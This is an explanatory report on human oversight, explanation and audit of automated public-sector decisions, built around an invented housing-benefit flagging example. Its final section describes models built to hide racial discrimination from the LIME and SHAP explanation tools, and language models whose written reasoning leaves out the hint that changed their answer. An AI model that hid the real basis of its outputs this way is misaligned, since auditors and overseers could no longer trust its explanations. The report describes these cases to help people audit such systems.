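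People who receive too many approval requests may start approving them automatically. IMDA therefore recommends short requests that make the risk clear, and suggests that organisations track how long reviewers take and how often they reject or change an action. It sets no target for either, and a low rejection rate can also mean that the agent is usually right. The housing department can interpret its rejection rate more easily because it knows that one flag in five is wrong. If its caseworkers approve 4,900 of the 5,000 proposed suspensions, they have approved at least 900 of the 1,000 wrongful ones.

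## How much harm human oversight prevents

The assessment methods count human review as a safeguard, so a department that adds a reviewer can usually record a lower residual risk. But a reviewer prevents harm only by overriding the system's wrong flags, and also causes losses when overriding correct ones. An assessor needs an estimate of how often each happens before accepting the lower risk rating.

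### The break-even catch rate

Suppose the housing department has caseworkers check all 5,000 flags before it suspends any payments. Each check costs £20, and the caseworkers mistakenly override 5% of the 4,000 correct flags. Their catch rate is the share of the 1,000 wrong flags that they override. The table compares two catch rates, using the earlier values of £1,500 for a correct suspension and £2,000 of harm for a wrongful one. Without caseworkers, the net gain was £3 million.

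| Item | 40% catch rate | 10% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | 400 × £2,000 = £800,000 | 100 × £2,000 = £200,000 |
| Savings lost on released right flags | 200 × £1,500 = £300,000 | £300,000 |
| Cost of checking | 5,000 × £20 = £100,000 | £100,000 |
| Effect of review | +£400,000 | −£200,000 |
| **Net gain with review** | **£3.4 million** | **£2.8 million** |

The department breaks even at a catch rate of 20%, where the caseworkers prevent £400,000 of harm and the review costs the same amount. Releasing one more percentage point of the right flags costs £60,000, while catching one more point of the wrong flags prevents £20,000 of harm. If caseworkers released 10% of the right flags instead of 5%, they would need to catch 35% of the wrong ones to break even. Caseworkers who released claims at random would always lose the department money.

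The break-even rate also depends on disputed values. If a wrongful suspension does £5,000 of harm on average, the rate falls to 8%. If the assessor treats the savings as a transfer between households and taxpayers, a mistaken release causes society no net loss, and the rate falls to 5%.

An overall catch rate does not show who benefits from human review. If reviewers caught 40% of mistakes for every group of claimants, they would prevent 8 of the 20 lost homes. If they instead caught only 50 of the 300 wrong flags on claimants with irregular earnings, whose files are harder to read, and 350 of the other 700, the overall rate would still be 40%, but they would prevent only about 5 lost homes.

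Forecasts of what human review will achieve can be optimistic. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of reviews of US food benefits, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that AI flags, and also tests rates of 60% and 100%. It sensibly counts the time reviewers spend on failed corrections. However, experiments on people given wrong advice suggest that an assessor should also test correction rates much lower than 60%.

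### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a caseworker suspends a valid claim because the system flagged it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. Caseworkers who see only flagged claims can't correct errors of omission, because they never see the unsound claims that the system missed.

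Doctors can follow wrong AI advice even after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted serious mistakes. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and the group with flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The course didn't prevent this effect, though it may have helped somewhat, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

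*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial of a remedy. All 72 doctors had training in AI, and three of their six cases came with wrong advice. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light showing how accurate three other AI models rated the advice. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A housing department could try something similar, but a traffic light based on the same faulty income records as the flag would probably be green when it should be red.

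These scores measure the quality of a doctor's reasoning, not how often doctors catch AI errors. An earlier experiment comes closer to measuring that. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

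| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If housing caseworkers caught wrong flags about as often as the least experienced radiologists overcame wrong suggestions, review would roughly break even. The comparison is loose because the radiologists used a simulated product and chose among several categories.

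Other studies show smaller effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of clinical decision support in which wrong advice made an incorrect judgement 26% more likely. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the US military academy with the general public. Participants completed an identification task themselves, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs. They switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other.

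The setting may explain part of the variation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work, while many of the nine used online workers with little reason to take care. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra work. A caseworker who can confirm a flag with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it has the same incentive to let errors stand. The department could reverse this by requiring the paragraph for a suspension instead.

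### Rejecting good advice

The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when following it would give better results. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre found that people can show this aversion and still let a biased system influence them (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

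The researchers recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or loan. Some decided alone, while others received advice from either an AI that ignored gender and nationality or one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI was advising them, and warned users of the second that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

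Participants followed the two AIs equally often. Those who decided alone favoured women, while those advised by the discriminatory AI favoured men. Participants also ignored much of the AI's advice, although most would have earned significantly more by always following it. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Their overrides partly reflected their own preferences about gender and nationality. A department that saw so many overrides might wrongly conclude that its reviewers' independence was protecting applicants from discrimination.

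Judges also often reject an algorithm's advice on whether to release or detain defendants before trial. In the large US city studied in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), judges overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations. It is difficult to count how many of these overrides were mistakes, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The researchers used the near-random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges to estimate this. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge didn't look worse just for being more lenient.

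Judges' overrides raised misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm. The NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study, reports that these judges paid more attention to facts the algorithm lacked, such as drug problems and whether someone could afford bail. The weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors, including race. They also released fewer people after hearing an unrelated case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial.

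### When people improve on the algorithm

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a different result from a randomised trial of 1,891 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. In about half of the hearings, the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation to demand cash bail or to release the person without it. Seeing the recommendation didn't reduce the judge's mistakes, but the algorithm alone would have made more mistakes than the judge, mainly by demanding bail from people who would not have offended.

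Judges in both places rejected harsh advice much more often than lenient advice. The Dane County percentages below come from the trial's case counts.

| | Overrode advice to release | Overrode advice to detain or demand cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County, advice shown | 11% | 48% |
| US city in Angelova and colleagues | 12% | 54% |

Overriding the algorithm seems to have helped in one place and hurt in the other, and part of the difference may come from how the researchers compared people with algorithms. In Dane County, the algorithm recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge working without it demanded bail in about 25%. The judge could therefore make fewer mistakes by being more lenient, without being better at ranking defendants by risk. Angelova and colleagues removed that advantage by holding the release rate fixed. The Dane County trial also evaluated only one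 judge, as Grimon and Mills point out in their study of child protection.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides the best evidence that human judgement can add something. It reports a randomised trial with 4,681 children who had been referred to a US child protection agency. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would later enter foster care.

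When the teams could see a child's score, hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower, although the agency didn't investigate more families overall. The workers didn't choose which families to investigate by score alone. Notes from their discussions suggest that with the score, they no longer had to search through a family's history and had more time to discuss what had changed at home. For legal and practical reasons, the researchers couldn't let the algorithm decide alone, but they estimated that it would probably have done worse than the workers did with its help.

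People can also partly correct an algorithm's bias. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruitment, shortlists from the AI alone scored at most 0.699 on a measure of gender fairness. The score rose to 0.791 after recruiters reviewed the recommendations, slightly below the 0.813 for recruiters who searched by themselves.

The social workers and the best judges had relevant information that the algorithm lacked. Housing caseworkers would often have such information too if they phoned claimants. The social workers also used the score to inform a decision they were already making, while a housing caseworker would start from a flag that suggests something is wrong.

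### Green's critique of oversight policies

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) described the general problem before most of these results appeared. It examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some emphasised officials' discretion to depart from the algorithm, and seven required human input to be "meaningful".

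Green found two flaws in the policies. First, most evidence suggested that people couldn't do what the policies asked of them. A rule against solely automated decisions encourages agencies to add a token reviewer. Officials with real discretion often override algorithms in ways that make decisions worse, and training and explanations don't reliably prevent this. The second flaw follows from the first. If politicians and the public believe a person will catch the mistakes, they may accept an algorithm they would otherwise reject. When the algorithm causes harm, front-line staff get the blame instead of the managers who bought it.

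Under one proposal, an agency should justify in writing why it wants to use an algorithm for a decision, and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification. The proposal also recommends that if officials don't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it.

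The trials with doctors and the European hiring experiment support Green's first point, and so do most of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study. But the child protection trial is a clear exception, and *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on courts, finds no evidence that judges rely too heavily on algorithms. In Virginia, automated recommendations influenced sentencing less over time. The general claim that people can't oversee algorithms now looks too strong. Green's remedy has held up better, because when results vary this much between settings, an agency has more reason to test its own reviewers.

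### The European Data Protection Supervisor's analysis and checklist

The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) examines twelve mistaken assumptions about oversight. The two about the technology are that a system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected and that it will hand difficult cases to a person. Others, about how people and machines work together, include the assumptions that automation doesn't affect human judgement and that a person can make up for a poor system. The last three are that reviewers know what to do, are able to do it and have suitable intentions.

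Several of the paper's examples involve officials who were allowed to intervene but couldn't easily do so. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but they had too many cases and too little training, and some managers discouraged or banned changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff had to check automated debt notices, but their targets rewarded the number of notices they sent.

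The EDPS followed this with a self-assessment list for EU institutions in May 2026, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. The table shows how the housing department could apply the checklist's main requirements.

| Reviewers need | The checklist includes | The housing department could |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during review, and breaks after demanding decisions | Limit each caseworker to 15 flags a day |
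| Information | Plain-language reasons for each output and a confidence score | Show the income record behind the flag and its date |
| Authority | A written right to override, and power to halt the system without reprisal | Let caseworkers keep a payment going without a manager's permission |
| Training | Practice on known failures and instruction about automation bias | Use past cases in which an employer paid two months' wages at once |

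For high-stakes decisions, the EDPS also wants more than one person to check independently. It recommends rotating staff between tasks and periodically testing their decisions without the system.

However, giving people more information can make their decisions worse. The EDPS's 2025 analysis describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with the help of an AI system. Their choices became less accurate when the system gave them a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation. A housing caseworker may likewise find the explanation "income differs from employer's return" convincing even when the return is out of date. Showing the records as well as the explanation would be safer.

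The EDPS says an institution should deal with the underlying risks before putting into use a system that needs frequent intervention to avoid harm. One in five of the housing system's flags is wrong, so by this standard the department should fix its income data before it hires reviewers. The checklist suggests measuring how many errors reviewers detect but sets no minimum detection rate. The department could set one somewhat above the break-even rate of 20%.

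### Measuring a catch rate

In a survey cited by the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84% of organisations that use AI said they checked automated outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. These figures don't show how many mistakes the checkers found.

The housing department could measure how many errors its caseworkers catch by adding made-up claims with wrong flags to the queue and blocking any resulting suspensions. Airport security already uses a similar method. Software adds pictures of fictional weapons to X-ray images at unpredictable times, then tells screeners whether they spotted them. If caseworkers rejected 80 out of 200 planted flags, their catch rate would be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 33% to 47%. With only 20 planted flags and the same catch rate, the interval would be roughly 20% to 60%, so the department couldn't be confident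 that review was worth its cost. The planted errors must be as hard to spot as real ones. The department would also need to plant correct flags, to measure how often caseworkers mistakenly release claims that were rightly flagged.

In a blind second review of real cases, another caseworker decides a random sample of flags without seeing the first decision, and an investigator then confirms which flags were wrong. Suppose the second caseworker finds 60 wrong flags, and the first had already caught 24 of them. The first caseworker's estimated catch rate is then 40%. This assumes that the two make independent mistakes. If they both miss the same errors because they read the same faulty records, the errors the second finds will be ones the first was more likely to catch, and the estimate will be too high. To find errors that both missed, an investigator could check a smaller sample by contacting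 employers directly.

The department could also have caseworkers record their own judgement before they see the system's, which would show how often a wrong flag changes a correct decision. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on automated software development and testing, recommends both this and planting faults. In the housing department, recording judgements first would work only if the queue included some unflagged claims, because otherwise caseworkers would know that the system had flagged every claim they saw.

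Override logs take the least effort to collect, but they are also the easiest source to misread. An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. We can't tell from that figure alone whether the officers were careless. For example, if only 1% of the housing flags were wrong, perfect reviewers would override 1% of them.

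A higher rate isn't necessarily better either. Both of the invented teams below override 12% of flags.

| | Wrong flags caught | Right flags released | Total overrides | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 400 | 200 | 600 | £3.4 million |
| Team B | 100 | 500 | 600 | £2.35 million |

The department therefore has to find out which overrides were correct and examine a sample of the flags caseworkers confirmed. A target for the override rate would be a mistake, because Team B could meet it by releasing claims at random.

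All these tests require a right answer. A caseworker can verify whether someone earned £900 in March, but officials may reasonably disagree about whether two people who share a flat are living as a couple. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that views of the correct outcome can also change over time, which makes it hard to prove that a machine improperly influenced a reviewer. It concludes that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now. For such cases, the department could at least measure whether caseworkers decide differently when they see a flag.

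Once the department has a reliable measure, it could randomly assign flags to different kinds of review, such as three minutes with the file or half an hour with a phone call. It would then know how many more mistakes the longer review catches, and could compare the value of catching them with what it pays caseworkers for the extra time.

### When systems act faster than people can review

Every catch rate depends on how much time reviewers have. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that reviewers who must approve each decision end up rubber-stamping when volume is high.

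Suppose the housing department replaces its yearly check with an AI agent that checks all 100,000 claims every month and flags the same share each time. That makes 60,000 flags a year, or 240 per working day. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take 16 caseworkers. If the department kept only two, each flag would get less than four minutes. If the two spent half an hour on each flag, they would finish 30 a day, and the backlog would grow by 210 a day. Claimants would be safe only if the department kept paying them until someone had reviewed the flag.

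*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, of which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. The same paper describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To make both equally reliable, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A department can't work out how many reviewers it needs from accuracy alone, so it should measure this in a trial.

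Reviewing a sample afterwards is much cheaper, but it prevents little of the immediate harm. If caseworkers review 10% of suspensions and catch 40% of the wrongful ones among them, they correct only 4% of all wrongful suspensions, and those claimants have already lost some money. The EDPS adds that mistakes affecting small groups may not appear in the sample. Sampling is better suited to finding repeated faults, such as a payroll update that causes the agent to make errors, which developers can then fix for everyone.

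Another AI model could review every case in time, but it might reject too many correct recommendations. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models as overseers, illustrates its measures with an overseer that rejects 99% of wrong recommendations and 58% of correct ones. With such an overseer, the original housing system would avoid almost all wrongful suspensions but release 2,320 unsound claims. Its net gain would fall from £3 million to £1.5 million, before counting the cost of running the second model.

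*Builder, Defender, Breaker* sensibly recommends that people overseeing fast systems approve individual actions only if they have more time to decide than a competent reviewer needs. Otherwise, the organisation should set limits in advance on what the system may do alone. The housing department could let its agent propose at most 30 suspensions a day, which is as many as two caseworkers can properly review. The agent would then have to put the strongest cases first, and a sudden fault couldn't stop thousands of payments overnight.

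### Responsibility and dignity

Keeping a person involved can be worthwhile even when they catch few mistakes. A legal article on the AI Act, also called *Better together*, identifies two reasons besides correcting errors. An AI system can't be legally liable, so oversight makes a human responsible for the decision. A person can also show empathy and consider individual circumstances. Green, despite his criticism of oversight policies, accepts that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context. The public seems to care about human involvement too. The ICO cites a survey in which 91% of British adults had concerns about computers making important decisions without human input.

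In the housing example, review with a 10% catch rate leaves the department £200,000 a year worse off, or £40 per flagged claim. A government could reasonably decide that £40 is worth paying so that nobody loses their rent money without first getting to explain themselves to an official who can change the outcome. This argument doesn't depend on how many claimants turn out to be right, because someone whose payment stops for good reason may still deserve a hearing.

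But the £40 pays for a hearing only if the caseworker speaks to the claimant. A signature on a letter adds no empathy, and the claimant may feel worse on learning that an official approved the mistake without reading the file. Similarly, it is fair to hold caseworkers responsible only if they can review cases properly. The EDPS warns against making reviewers scapegoats for failures caused by poor design, bad procedures or pressure from managers. A caseworker with four minutes per flag can't fairly be blamed for a wrongful suspension, so the senior official who set that workload should be answerable for it.

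A department that keeps reviewers for these reasons should state them in its assessment as reasons of fairness. It shouldn't lower the residual risk rating because of the reviewers until it has measured how many wrong flags they catch.

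## What must be explained, recorded and open to audit

A caseworker can catch a wrong flag only by seeing what it is based on. The claimant and an outside auditor also need information, but for different purposes. Suppose a claimant states earnings of £900 a month, and the housing system flags her claim because her employer reported paying her £1,800 in March, which was two months' wages paid at once. The claimant needs a reason she can check and answer. The caseworker needs both records, their dates and some idea of how often flags like this are wrong. An auditor reviewing the case a year later needs to reconstruct what the system and the staff did, and to test the system on other claims.

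No single document can do all of this. The claimant would learn almost nothing useful from the supplier's technical file, and an auditor couldn't tell from one clear letter whether the system makes the same mistake with thousands of other people.

### Canada's rules on explanation

In Canada, a system's impact level determines how much a department has to explain. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive, a department with a Level I system only has to publish a general explanation of common decisions. From Level II upwards, it must also explain the individual decision to anyone it denies a benefit or service.

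The Government of Canada kept this division in its November 2024 proposal and added detail. The published explanation would cover the system's role, the input data, their source and the criteria for evaluating them, the output, and the results of any reviews or audits. The individual explanation would give the main factors behind the output, such as the weight of certain facts, and describe how officials used that output.

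The housing department would owe individual explanations at both Level II and Level III, so the single mitigation point that determines whether a person must make the final decision does not affect this duty. The word "denial" could affect it, because a department might argue that it has only suspended a payment. Giving reasons for any decision that stops or reduces a payment would be fairer, since the rent is due either way.

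### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

European law has been less clear about what an explanation must contain. The Court of Justice of the EU settled part of the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed that further details were a trade secret. The score it sent her showed very good credit, so an Austrian court suspected that the information was untrue.

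An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the agency to disclose the customer's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that the customer could check the agency's explanation.

The Court of Justice of the EU did not adopt this list, but ruled that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would suffice, and a complicated system does not excuse a company from this duty. The judges suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. If her real assessment differed from the one the agency had reported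 to her, the agency would have to explain the difference.

The judges ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a rule that normally refused access when it would compromise a trade secret, and the judges found this incompatible with EU law.

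The customer gets an explanation she can understand but may be unable to verify. Verification depends on an authority with the time and skill to test a scoring model. Most people would have struggled to use the expert's list, but a lawyer or advice charity could have used it to find mistakes that affect many customers. It would be better for a public body to provide the short explanation automatically and the detailed one on request, since a housing department has few commercial secrets of its own to protect.

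Companies that explain too little can face fines. In 2022, Sweden's data protection authority fined the payment company Klarna. Klarna's privacy notice listed the types of data behind its credit decisions but not the circumstances that led to a refusal (Mike, *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, 2026). Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 after it automatically rejected credit card applications and failed to explain the rejections properly (Clyde & Co, *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000 Fine*, 2025).

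### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

The ruling applies to solely automated decisions. According to Mike, national courts disagree about whether the right to information extends beyond them. If a caseworker at the housing department genuinely decides each suspension, a claimant may therefore have a weaker right to know how the system came to flag their case.

Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap. It covers decisions a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output, even if a person makes the final decision. Someone who suffers a legal or similarly significant effect, and considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Hospes, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Enlightenment 4.0*, a report for Austria's social affairs ministry, point out that the article doesn't specify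 what information the explanation must include. A department could try to comply by writing that the system compares records and a caseworker then decides, without explaining why the system flagged this particular claim.

The Act also leaves unclear when the right to an explanation begins. The amended *Article 113* applies the Act from 2 August 2026 and does not list Article 86 among the postponed parts, but the rules for classifying a system as high-risk don't apply to benefit systems until 2 December 2027. A claimant who asked for an explanation today could therefore be told that, legally, no system is high-risk yet. Article 86 also sets no deadline for answering a request, so an explanation could arrive after the claimant has been evicted, when it is of little use.

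### Two letters about one suspension

The housing department could send the claimant with the £1,800 payment this letter:

> We use an automated system that considers income, address, household and payment history. Your claim received a risk score of 0.9. We have suspended your payments.

Like Klarna's notice, this lists types of data without giving a reason. The score is accurate, but the claimant doesn't know what it measures or what would lower it, so she can only reply that the department is wrong, without being able to say what it got wrong.

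A better letter would be:

> We suspended your housing benefit on 4 April. You told us that you earn £900 a month, but your employer reported paying you £1,800 in March. Our computer system compared these figures and flagged your claim. A caseworker approved the suspension without contacting your employer. If the figures had matched, the system would not have flagged your claim. If your employer paid you for more than one month at once, you can call us or send your payslips for February and March. A caseworker will reply within two working days and can restart your payments.

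The claimant can now recognise the mistake and knows how to correct it. The letter includes the fact that nobody called the employer. This embarrasses the department, but it matters to her because it shows that an easy check might resolve the problem.

The letter doesn't give the size of the difference that triggers a flag. If the department told everyone that the system ignores differences below £250, a dishonest claimant could understate her earnings by £249. That is a good reason to keep the exact limit confidential, but not to hide the employer's figure. If the claimant insists on knowing the limit, the department would have to let the authority or a court decide whether to disclose it, under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling.

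### Information for the caseworker

Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret and use its output. The provider must supply instructions covering the system's capabilities and limitations, the oversight measures, the hardware and maintenance it needs, and how its logging works, as VDE's *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) summarises.

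Most of this describes the system in general. The instructions must describe its technical ability to explain an output, but only "where applicable", so a supplier might provide a good manual and a screen that shows only a score. The department would do better to require the missing information in its contract. For the flag in the example, the screen should show both income records and warn that double wage payments often cause false alarms.

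Error rates for each type of flag would also help. Overall, one housing flag in five is wrong, but flags for income differences might be wrong 15% of the time and flags for joint tenancies 45%. A caseworker who knows only the overall rate may spend too much time on income flags and too little on joint tenancy flags.

### Documentation and logs under the AI Act

The provider must prepare technical documentation before a high-risk system goes on the market and keep it up to date. Article 11 requires the documentation to cover the system's design, data, testing and risk management in enough detail for authorities to assess whether the system complies. The July 2026 amendments let more companies use a simplified form. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the form is now open to companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million.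 A supplier of benefits software could easily be that small, but its size doesn't determine how many tenants a mistake affects.

Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically. These logs can show what the system did on a given day, while technical documentation describes how it should work. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That may be too short, because if a department suspends a family's payment in January and the family loses its home in September, nobody is obliged to have kept the January log.

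The draft logging standard, prEN 18229-1, part of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, would deal with this problem. If a hazardous situation can cause irreversible harm, the draft requires the provider to plan to keep logs until the harm can be identified and attributed. Providers would also have to decide how traceable their system needs to be, and keep reassessing which events to log. The definition of an event includes an expected change that doesn't happen, so the housing system could log that the monthly income file didn't arrive.

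However, the draft defines traceability narrowly. The logs must let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and operated within its intended purpose. A housing model could meet both requirements and still wrongly flag the claimant, because comparing income records is its intended purpose. The department would need further records to explain her suspension.

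This logging standard was originally going to cover transparency and human oversight too, but those subjects now have separate drafts. Transparency is in part 2, prEN 18229-2, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Human oversight is in part 3, which the German public had until 7 October 2026 to comment on, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The logging standard is planned for publication on 30 May 2027, about six months before the duties for benefit systems begin.

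The risk management file in the CEN-CENELEC draft includes the test plan, so an auditor could check whether the supplier set a limit of five lost homes before or after seeing the test results. The auditor couldn't tell this from logs alone, because they record only what the system did, not which harms its developers thought acceptable.

### What a log needs to contain

To reconstruct the claimant's suspension, an auditor would need records from both the software and the staff. The entries below are invented.

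| Field | Example | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Claim number and time of flag | 48213; 3 April, 02:14 | The order of events |
| Model version and flag limit | Version 3.2; 0.6 | Whether the department used the version it had assessed |
| Inputs, with source and date | £900 from the claim form, 10 January; £1,800 from the employer, 31 March | Whether the records were current and comparable |
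| Output | Score 0.9; flagged | Whether the same inputs produce the same score again |
| What the caseworker saw | Both incomes, but no payslips | Whether a proper review was possible |
| Review | Opened 4 April, 09:12; approved 09:15; reason "income" | The time taken and who was responsible |
| Action and letter | Payment stopped 4 April; copy of the letter | Whether the stated reason matches the recorded one |
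| Challenge and result | Payslips received 9 April; payment restarted 11 April | How long the mistake lasted |

The department has to store the input values, not just a link to the income database. If the employer corrects its return in May, an auditor who follows the link will find £900 and may conclude that the system reported a difference that never existed.

These logs would contain a lot of personal information. The department should restrict who can read them and delete details not needed to reconstruct the decision. Deleting everything early would protect claimants' privacy but could remove the only evidence of how the department treated them.

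The override records that Canada proposed in 2024 would be much more useful if they included reasons. An entry marked only "flag rejected" adds one to the override count, but if it also included the reason, such as "two months' wages in one payment", developers could find the same fault in other claims.

### Peer review and access to suppliers' software

An auditor also needs someone to grant access to the system. In Canada, outside experts review the system before launch, following the government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

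| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General explanation for the public | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Individual explanation after a denial | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minimum number of expert reviewers | None | One | One | Two |

The reviewers first check the department's answers to the impact questionnaire. If they find discrepancies that call for an updated assessment, they should pause the review until the department has addressed them. This check could catch a housing team that chose the lowest score for questions it had never investigated. Reviewers then examine issues such as data quality, fairness, privacy and security, and classify their concerns as major or minor. The department must publish the full review or a plain-language summary before the system goes into use.

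The process has two weaknesses. Reviewers should have access to the model only "where possible", and they don't have to reproduce its outputs, so a review can consist largely of reading what the department wrote. The department also chooses the reviewers, may pay them and decides whether their conflicts of interest are acceptable. The Government of Canada lists payment as a possible conflict of interest and recommends reviewers from outside the department. Having a central body assign the reviewers would be safer still.

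The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires the government to retain the right to access and test every released version of supplier-owned software when an audit, investigation or court case requires it. The government may also authorise outsiders to do this. The department has to obtain these rights when it buys the system, because a supplier has little reason to grant them after something has gone wrong. Under the 2023 text, the department must also keep a copy of each released version. Otherwise, an auditor investigating a decision made by version 3.2 could be testing version 4.

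These rights belong to the government, and a claimant can't use them. The 2023 text also required departments to release custom source code that the government owned, with some exceptions, but the 2024 proposal dropped this requirement. The change matters less for machine-learning systems, because outsiders can't reproduce a flag from the code without the trained model and the input data.

### Whether the stated reasons are true

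A clear explanation can still be false. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it gives the factors that produced the output. Developers of complex models often generate explanations afterwards with separate tools, the best known being LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs them through the model and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP divides the model's score among the facts of the case by averaging how much the score changes when each fact is added, over every possible order of adding them.

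Suppose the claimant in the example has also recently moved, and the system flags any claim with a score of at least 0.6. The model gives these scores:

| Facts in the claim | Score |
|---|---|
| No income difference, no move | 0.1 |
| Move only | 0.2 |
| Income difference only | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.9 |

Adding the income difference raises the score by 0.4 if it comes first and by 0.7 if it comes second, so SHAP assigns it the average, 0.55. The move raises the score by 0.1 if it comes first and by 0.4 if it comes second, so its value is 0.25. The two values add up to 0.8, the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

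If the claimant hadn't moved, her score would have been 0.5 and the system wouldn't have flagged her, though a caseworker who saw these numbers would probably name income as the reason. The better letter above is true but incomplete, because either change would have prevented the flag. The department should mention both, especially if people who move often are mostly poorer tenants.

Explanation tools can also miss a factor completely. In 2020, Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues built models that discriminated by race on real cases but not on the artificial cases that LIME and SHAP create. The tools then often listed harmless factors as the main reasons for the models' decisions. A supplier would have to build such a model deliberately, but an auditor can't assume that it hasn't. In 2024, Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques and colleagues proved more generally that, for sufficiently complex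 models, methods such as SHAP can do no better than random guessing at predicting how the output would respond to a changed input. They found that changing the input and running the model again can work better.

Language models can write explanations of their own answers, which are easier to read but no more certain to be true. In a 2025 experiment, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. In the other cases, a reader would have found a plausible argument that left out what had changed the answer.

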